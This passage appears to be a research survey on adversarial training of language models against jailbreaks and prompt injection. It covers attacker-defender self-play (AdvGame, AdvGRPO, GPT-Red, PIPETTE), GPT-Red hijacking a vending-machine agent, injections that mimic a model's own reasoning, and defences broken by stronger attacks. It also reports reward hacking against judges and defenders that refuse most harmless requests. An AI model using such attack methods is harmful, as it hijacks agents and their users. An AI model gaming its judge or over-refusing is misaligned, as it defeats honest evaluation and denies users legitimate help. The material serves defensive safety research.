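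Paulus and colleagues did not test a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so the case for swapping rests on this argument. AdvGame outperformed the zero-sum Self-RedTeam, but the two systems also differ in their judges, weights and training algorithms. Self-RedTeam may have less of this problem, because its judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless, which would earn the attacker less than a harmful answer.

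### Learning from comparisons

For each seed, AdvGame's attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two answers to each. The judge first checks whether each prompt keeps the seed's meaning, and a prompt that doesn't can never beat one that does. The judge then compares a pair of answers and picks a winner. To compare the two prompts, it uses the better answer to each, so the attacker in effect trains against a slightly improved defender.

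AdvGame's main version learns from these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*, the defender's loss is

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, π is the current model, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original and β sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The attacker uses the same formula for its prompts.

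Comparing two acceptable answers can produce a training signal if the judge can tell which is better. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because judge models are poor at scoring a single answer accurately and better at choosing between two.

AdvGame generates prompts and answers during training with running averages of recent versions of its models, not the latest versions, and this also turned out to be important. The method resembles the averaging in fictitious play, except that AdvGame averages the networks' weights instead of the players' moves.

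### How much the attacker matters

As Paulus and colleagues point out, the ideal defender doesn't in principle depend on the attacker, because it would give the best answer to every possible prompt. But a real model trains on only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the attacker determines which ones.

Each benchmark below uses a fixed list of prompts and measures attack success as the share that draw an answer a judge labels harmful. As used here, HarmBench consists of harmful requests with ready-made jailbreaks. WildJailbreak contains requests disguised with tactics collected from real users, and DAN contains jailbreaks that people shared online.

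Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks. The fixed-attack defender soon gave almost no harmful answers to its training prompts, so those prompts provided little further training signal. But WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it 51% of the time, compared with 27% for Self-RedTeam's self-play defender and 74% for the original model, Qwen2.5-14B. When both defenders were also trained on ordinary conversations, the gap narrowed, with success rates of 50% against the fixed-attack defender and 37% against the self-play defender. On DAN, the rate was then about 10% for both.

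AdvGame produced larger improvements on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, cutting attack success on HarmBench from 31.6% to 4.7%. The table shows the results when Paulus and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
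| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest models write the text, without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Freezing the attacker's skill doubled attack success on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench. The attacker still learned the required format and wrote new prompts throughout training. Replacing comparisons with separate scores hurt results more on all three benchmarks, and removing the averaging hurt them most. In this system, the quality of the judge's signal and the stability of training mattered more than whether the attacker improved.

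Both players earned higher training rewards in the version with separate scores, so it would have looked better to anyone watching those rewards. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing what the judge is meant to measure. They don't claim that comparisons are always better, and suggest that an improved reward model might narrow the gap.

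The averaging result also didn't hold for GRPO, the group-based method explained earlier. When Paulus and colleagues replaced DPO with GRPO, training became unstable and HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time. With averaged models, the attack success rate rose to 33.6%.

### A stronger attacker for the same defender

Bullwinkel and colleagues did get GRPO to work, and they tested the effect of attacker strength more directly by training the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

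| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced the more robust defender, but that defender also refused more harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from general caution. Chance could also explain part of it, since three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak. The figures aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's, because the two teams graded answers differently and got different HarmBench results for the same original model (18.8% and 31.6%).

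The attacker's initial skill also mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues normally trained the attacker alone before starting to update the defender. When they skipped this stage, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 22% to 32%, and results varied much more between runs. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the defender quickly dominated and its reward levelled off. A capable attacker gave the defender failures to learn from in the first rounds.

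Removing a model's safety training does not produce a strong attacker. Against GPT-4.1, a version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed succeeded on 25.5% of HarmBench requests in a single turn, while AdvGRPO's trained version succeeded on 79.5%. With up to five turns, the trained attacker reached 91%.

Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series defender against three kinds of opponent: a frozen model working from instructions, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Training against the co-trained attacker gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender on direct prompt injections held out from training. Later versions of this attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the two sides were not simply cycling through the same strategies.

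### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker can keep winning with one tactic, and a defender trained against it may learn to resist little else. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its prompts ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of prompts, presumably because the defender learned to resist whatever the attacker overused.

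Updating the defender doesn't always keep the attacks varied, though. AdvGRPO's attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may be why the defender remained weak on DAN. They tried two methods that encourage varied wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

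*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out several possible causes of this narrowing. The defender's updates might drive it, some attacks might work better against any defender, or the attacker's training might too strongly reinforce attacks that succeed early. These causes call for different remedies, so the study includes a comparison with a frozen defender.

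In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then included several defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that no single trick worked on all of them and the attacker had to probe for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed against others. The population of defenders keeps the attacker varied, unlike the population in AlphaStar's league, which was used to keep the main agents robust.

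### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model. It mostly practised prompt injection, on tasks such as web browsing, reading email and writing software. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system selects a task, the files and conversation that go with it, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert material and what the attack should achieve, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
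3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
6. Judges or programs score whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

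The trial runs in step 3 make the attacker better at searching for attacks. In a separate test with a frozen attacker, revising an attack after seeing the defender's response worked more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

The checks in step 4 limit the attacker to what a real one could do. For example, it may alter one search result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions. Some checks also limit an attack's length or format. For jailbreaks, the system rejects any prompt that contains the forbidden content and asks for it in another form, since the answer would give an attacker nothing new. AdvGRPO needs similar rules. Its attacker gets a reward of 0 if it answers the harmful request itself, and its defender gets 0 if it switches to another script, which could confuse the judge.

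GPT-Red's skills carried over to systems outside its training. One was an AI agent that runs a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red changed the price of an expensive item, ordered a new product for sale at a fraction of its cost and cancelled another customer's order. In ten held-out data-theft exercises, it matched GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled.

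### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then added its attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. Some attacks imitate the defending model's own reasoning, so that the model treats an outsider's instructions as its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a difficult set of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. The two models are several versions apart, and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. The test attacks also came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained to specialise in this method.

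Much of the other testing also used GPT-Red or related attackers. Five of the six benchmarks for direct prompt injection contained attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. This test is demanding because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6, but a defender trained on an attacker's output may have learned the patterns in that attacker's attacks.

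Wallace and colleagues tried to make some of these tests harder than the training. They sorted GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each area, and the whole area of agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out groups, so some of what it learned generalized, but many attacks still succeeded.

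Two tests used attacks that GPT-Red had not written. One replayed human-written attacks from the 2025 competition. After the researchers corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. The other test used TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from an online game, and GPT-5.6 also improved on GPT-5.1 there. These tests provide more independent evidence than tests using GPT-Red's attacks, but both collections are fixed, so the people who wrote the attacks had no chance to look for GPT-5.6's particular faults.

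Fixed collections also can't show which model is safer once models saturate them. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests.

The smaller systems also did worse against new attacks than against fixed ones. On HarmBench requests, attack success rates against AdvGame's Qwen defender were 7.2% for PAIR and 10.0% for TAP, two methods in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt. The rate was 25.3% for GCG, which searches for character strings that work, whether or not they are readable. AdvGame's attacker writes only ordinary language, so the defender was not trained against such strings. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time against Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter defender, down from 76% before training.

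### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training can make a model refuse too much because refusal is a good response to uncertainty. Suppose a share *q* of the suspicious-looking prompts a defender receives are harmful, and it can't distinguish them from the harmless ones. Under the illustrative Self-RedTeam rewards above, refusing all of them earns 2*q* on average, and answering all of them earns −2*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 4*q*. Refusing earns more whenever *q* is above 1/3.

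If half the prompts are harmful, refusing every prompt earns 1 and answering every prompt earns 0. A defender that learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones earns 2, but this rewards learning the difference only if training includes harmless prompts that look suspicious. Otherwise, the defender can also earn 2 by refusing every suspicious prompt and answering the rest.

The next table shows this trade-off on WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues made all the measurements. LifelongSA is an earlier system that trained attackers and defenders in turn.

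| Defender | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 100% |
| with Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| with AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| with Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| with AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3-8B with LifelongSA | 0.1% | 11.2% |

LifelongSA's results on harmful prompts were nearly perfect, but it refused almost nine in ten harmless prompts. In an even more extreme case, Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 92.4% of the harmless requests in another test, XSTest, to answering 0.4% after training with a method that attacks a model's internal signals instead of its prompts.

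AdvGame degraded Llama's performance much more than Qwen's. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the weaker Llama attacker, which they think wrote too few harmless prompts that looked dangerous. The Llama defender became more likely to refuse prompts styled like jailbreaks, but not prompts with alarming words in general. XSTest requests contain such words without resembling jailbreaks, and the share the defender answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

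This explanation seems to conflict with AdvGRPO, where the stronger attacker led to more refusals. The results may differ because AdvGame's attacker disguises harmless requests, so a better attacker gives the defender more practice at recognising them. In AdvGRPO, only harmful requests come through the attacker, and harmless ones reach the defender unaltered. A stronger attacker there makes only the harmful prompts more varied, which teaches the defender to distrust unusual prompts.

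Training details also make a large difference. The Llama defender that Liu and colleagues trained answered 93.6% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while the copy that Paulus and colleagues trained from the public code answered 72.8%. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama without private reasoning, it answered 52.8%.

GPT-Red's defenders have to complete the user's task as well as resist the attack, so stopping work when something looks suspicious doesn't earn full reward. Wallace and colleagues say they measure excessive refusal in GPT-5.6 but give no figure for it.

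### Lost usefulness

A defender can answer every harmless request but give poor answers. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on Self-RedTeam's game rewards alone, its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Training on fixed attacks caused a similar drop. Adding examples of the original model's own answers to the training restored the win rate to 38.1%, but made the model somewhat less safe, with attack success on WildJailbreak rising from 27% to 37%.

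Because all harmless answers earned the same reward, the reward did nothing to stop this decline, but it was not the only cause. A version trained without the private reasoning format kept a win rate of 37.7% with no extra examples.

AdvGame's judge compares the quality of answers to harmless requests, and its defenders kept more of their ability. On ArenaHard, another test of open-ended answers, AdvGame raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama's from 33.6 to 41.0, while Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's to 13.6. Qwen's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly with AdvGame, from 29.9 to 27.6. AdvGRPO hardly changed its defender's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but these tests do not measure the quality of longer answers.

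## Whether the strength of the red team is what limits safety training

In AdvGRPO, training against the larger attacker produced a more robust defender than training against the smaller one. But in AdvGame, using a worse judge reduced robustness more than using an attacker that stopped improving. A red team can limit safety training because it is too weak to find the defender's faults, because it keeps finding the same fault, or because the judge miscounts its successes. A stronger attacker fixes only the first problem, and the other two each need a different remedy.

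### Stronger attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

Developers usually test such defences by replaying old attacks or running general-purpose searches with little compute. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more compute. One method trained an attacker with GRPO, giving it five tries at each target and a score after each. Another kept a varied pool of promising attacks and had a language model rewrite them, for up to 800 queries per test case.

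The table shows results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. The old attack is a single standard template. The search counts as successful in a test case if it finds at least one injection that works.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, old attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, old attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
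|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The old attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that template would have given any defence on this model a perfect score.

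Three of the 12 defences, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, used training on attacks prepared in advance. The reported success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training produced real robustness only when the search for attacks ran inside the training loop.

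These results show that weak attackers had missed serious faults. They don't show how much more robust a defender would become if it were trained on the stronger attacks, because Nasr and colleagues did not train one.

Human attackers did better still. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios overlapped with the automated tests. In each of these 29, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a search whose results varied a lot between runs. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

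### The capability gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how an attacker's success depends on how capable it is compared with its target. They ran four automated jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of models, after removing the attackers' safety training so they would not refuse. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a HarmBench request worked, and each pair's result came from its most successful method.

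The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to represent capability. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, both as fractions, the gap is

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

and the median trend for the success rate *s* is

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against a target with the same score. An attacker that scores 80% succeeds on 68% of requests against a target that scores 62%. If the two swap roles, the rate falls to 9%. An attacker that stays the same while its target improves will therefore succeed less and less often, until the attacker's reward is nearly flat.

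Safety training can change this relationship. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to how Meta trained them. The Llama 2 models also refused some harmless requests. Training can strengthen the attacker too, as it did in AdvGRPO, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a general test score may not capture such specialised skill. They also predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve, but they assume that a person attacks like a model that scores 89.8%.

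Differences in safety training probably explain why a model's capability predicted little about its resistance to attack in a large public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an injection usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

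Those percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it to the judges, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants also broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which is much less reassuring than the 0.5% figure.

Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

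They also took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A strong model may therefore learn almost nothing from attacks collected against a weak one.

### Many successes with few strategies

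An attacker can succeed often and still teach the defender little. Suppose a defender has five weaknesses. One attacker breaks 70 of 100 tasks by exploiting the same weakness each time, and another breaks 33 by exploiting three different ones. If training fixes every weakness the attacker exploits, four remain after training against the first attacker and two after training against the second.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each tool attacked a frozen agent on 560 tasks. The researchers trained a copy of the agent on every successful attack, then tested it on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks it had not trained on. Two of these were searches that could make around 250 attempts per task.

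Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the most effective of the three test attacks hijacked the agent in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, in which the most effective attack hijacked the agent. In the imitation rows, the agent learned to copy the actions it had taken when no injection was present. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

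| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training against PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four setups. Only the difference between 19 and 11 is large; the others are one or two tasks. These results show that breaking more training tasks doesn't guarantee a more robust defender, but they are weak evidence that RL-Hammer's attacks are better training material in general.

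He and colleagues think both tools kept reusing a few strategies. The tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording or by the randomness of the attacker's word choices, so an attacker can satisfy either measure by rephrasing the same trick.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE instead rewards the attacker for finding new strategies. After each successful attack, a language model describes how the text diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system turns these descriptions into vectors and looks for a small dictionary of basic strategies that can reconstruct them. With the descriptions as the columns of a matrix *X*, it chooses a dictionary *D* and weights *Γ* to minimise

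½ ‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second keeps most weights at zero, so that each description uses only a few strategies.

When the attacker succeeds again, another language model grades how fully the strategies in the dictionary explain the new attack. The system converts the grade to a number *E* between 0 and 1 and adds this reward to the usual one for success:

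coverage reward = success × (1 − *E*)

Here success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful rewording of a known trick has an *E* near 1 and earns almost no bonus. A successful attack with an *E* of 0.25 earns a bonus of 0.75. A novel attack that fails earns nothing. The system regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

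He and colleagues checked whether the attackers were still finding new strategies by building a dictionary from each attacker's successful attacks and measuring how well it explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or declined, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models, respectively.

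Training on PIPETTE's attacks also produced the most robust agent in all four setups. This doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training tasks and collected the most attacks. The fairest comparison is on Qwen3-4B, where PIPETTE broke 70.54% of training tasks and PISmith broke 68.75%. Agents trained there with reinforcement learning were hijacked on 8 test tasks when they used PIPETTE's attacks and 19 when they used PISmith's. With imitation, the counts were 1 and 5. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the two collections also differed in size and sampling, and the researchers did not compare the grading model's coverage judgements with human ones.

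PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent received a reward of 1 if it completed the user's task without obeying the injection, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that ignored the injection but stopped work early scored the same as one that obeyed it. PIPETTE adds a reward for each token, or piece of text, that is more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection than when it is told to follow it. It also rewards the agent for checking whether each planned action serves the user's request. With both additions, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% under the 0-or-1 reward and 61.9% before training.

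The complete system lowered the success rate of the stronger search from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. With an earlier defence, the rate on Qwen3.6-27B was 30%. The search used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, so a more capable attacker might succeed more often.

PIPETTE's design depends partly on attacking a frozen agent, against which a trick that works once keeps working. Danskin's theorem supports training on the single worst attack, but only if the attacker searches again after each update. In Self-RedTeam, updating the defender already discouraged the attacker from repeating itself, and GPT-Red faced several defenders for a similar reason. Variety rewards are therefore likely to matter most when a developer collects attacks in one pass. He et al. leave repeated rounds for future work and warn that an attacker starting afresh against the trained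 agent might succeed too rarely to learn.

### When the judge miscounts

A judge that mislabels an attack gives both the attacker and the defender the wrong reward. If it counts a harmless answer as a successful attack, the attacker learns to produce more attacks that fool the judge, while the defender loses reward for acceptable behaviour and may start refusing harmless requests. If it misses a successful attack, the defender is rewarded for a harmful answer, and the attacker has less incentive to exploit that weakness again.

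As the defender improves, false successes make up a larger share of the attacks that the judge counts as successful. This would happen, for example, with a judge that counts 3% of failed attacks as successes and misses 10% of real successes.

| Real success rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 23% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 62% |
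| 0.5% | 3.4% | 87% |

The same judge works well enough for training a weak defender but poorly for training a strong one. If the judge wrongly marked one attack as a success in a group of eight that all failed, GRPO would give that attack an advantage of +2.65, so training would push the attacker strongly towards attacks that the judge misjudges.

Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker exploit its scoring in this way. The attacker was trying to make a model protected by StruQ produce a particular phrase, and found that repeating text raised the score without revealing anything about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In their human competition, the automatic checks also failed sometimes, and people had to rule on appeals. The researchers call automated judges unreliable but don't give an error rate.

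Measurements of judge error are scarce. Dziemian and colleagues used programs to check what the agent did and a language model to check whether its answer hid the attack. The answer had to score above 7 out of 10. They took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not test it on their own data. Grading can also differ between teams, as it did for AdvGame and AdvGRPO.

In one experiment, a better judge did not make an attacker stronger. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, changed the judge that scored its attempts during the attack, and measured the results with a separate judge. Better judges picked out the most promising attempt more reliably, which raised the success rate when only that attempt counted. But the chance that at least one of 25 attempts worked hardly changed.

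That result applies to a search by a fixed attacker. In training, the judge's choices determine what the attacker and defender learn, so mistakes can accumulate. The judge's scale also matters for some searches. Nasr and colleagues had a language model score attempts from 1 to 10 in their evolutionary search. They explain that a pass-or-fail score would have turned the search into random guessing, because it couldn't show which failed attacks had come close.

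### What the laboratories do

AI companies red-team their models with both automated attackers and people. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on prompt injections in simulated web pages, rewarding it for recognising and refusing malicious instructions. The company also hires expert human testers. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported that over 400 external testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing GPT-5.

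Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* concludes that giving testers deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. The company gave American and British government testers early versions of its safeguards, along with models that had different levels of protection, including none.

For several years, people had a clear advantage over automated attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that people succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. The people could use several turns of conversation, but the automated attacks only one.

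Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, Anvil, appears to have reversed that advantage in some areas. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's announcement in November, gives results for three kinds of test:

- **Biosecurity.** Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations of tests and tied in the other. In one earlier bug bounty, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for three more.
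- **Cybersecurity.** Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and 3.5 hours.
- **Information leaks.** Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning. Human experts had needed about 102,200.

These figures show that Anvil is fast and can find severe faults. The biosecurity comparison measured how serious the jailbreaks were, not how many different weaknesses each side found, so Anvil may miss some that people find. The figures also don't show how much more robust a model becomes after training on Anvil's attacks.

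Companies still pay people to find attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the competition Dziemian and colleagues described has run repeatedly since late 2025, and that several AI developers are sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty for prompt injection. This suggests they expect people to find something their own systems miss, though it doesn't show how much.

### Which limit applies

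Nasr and colleagues' results leave little doubt that the attacker's strength is the main limit when a defender has been trained or tested only against old attacks. Strength can become the limit again after successful training, when the attacker wins too rarely to learn. Between these stages, an attacker that often beats a frozen defender may be limited by a lack of variety instead, as PIPETTE's comparison on Qwen3-4B suggests.

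The judge's quality matters least when a program can check the outcome, such as whether an agent sent a forbidden email, and more when someone has to decide whether a long answer is harmful or merely unhelpful. AdvGame did much worse with a poorer judge on a task of the second kind, and a stronger attacker would not have corrected the judge's scores.

Developers can often tell which problem they have by manually checking a sample of the attacks that the judge counted as successes. If many are false positives, the judge needs to be improved before the attacker. If the successes are real but rely on the same few strategies, the attacker needs more variety. If there are hardly any successes, the next step should be a more capable attacker, more search or human testers.

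## Adversaries that help a judge tell good answers from adequate ones

Attackers like those in the last two sections rely on a judge to decide when they have won, so they can't teach a learner about faults that the judge misses. A critic is an adversary that helps the judge. It reads the learner's answer and earns a reward for pointing out a fault that the judge can then check.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of a 600-line payroll program. Five of them treat 2000 as an ordinary year because they leave out the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years. The judge reads all eight, misses the error and gives every version a 1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal. A critic then suggests running each program on the date 29 February 2000. The five faulty versions crash, so the judge can easily confirm an error it could not have found alone. It now gives those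 five a 0 and the other three a 1, which makes the advantages −0.77 and +1.29.

A critic that earns its reward by winning will also object to good programs. Let *a* be the probability that the judge rejects a flawed answer after hearing the critic, and *b* the probability that it rejects a good one. On average, a good answer then earns 1 − *b* and a flawed one earns 1 − *a*, so the reward separates them by

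(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*) = *a* − *b*

A stronger critic finds more real faults, which raises *a*. It may also get better at inventing faults, which raises *b*. If it can win every time, both are 1 and every answer gets the same reward again, 0 instead of 1. In the payroll example, running the program keeps *b* near 0, because a sound program doesn't crash.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents against each other in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

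A debate can be much shorter than the full argument for an answer, because each reply takes up only one point. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16. There are 6, and she has wrongly counted 9. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
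|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether 9 is prime. For a range of about a trillion numbers, Bob would need 40 challenges, and the judge would still test only one number.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which additional questions this could help a judge settle. They replace the human with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The table shows which questions *H* can settle as the agents take more turns.

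| What the judge sees | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question *q* | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| A proposed solution *x* | Some *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| A solution and a reply *y* | Some *x* gives *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of turns | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

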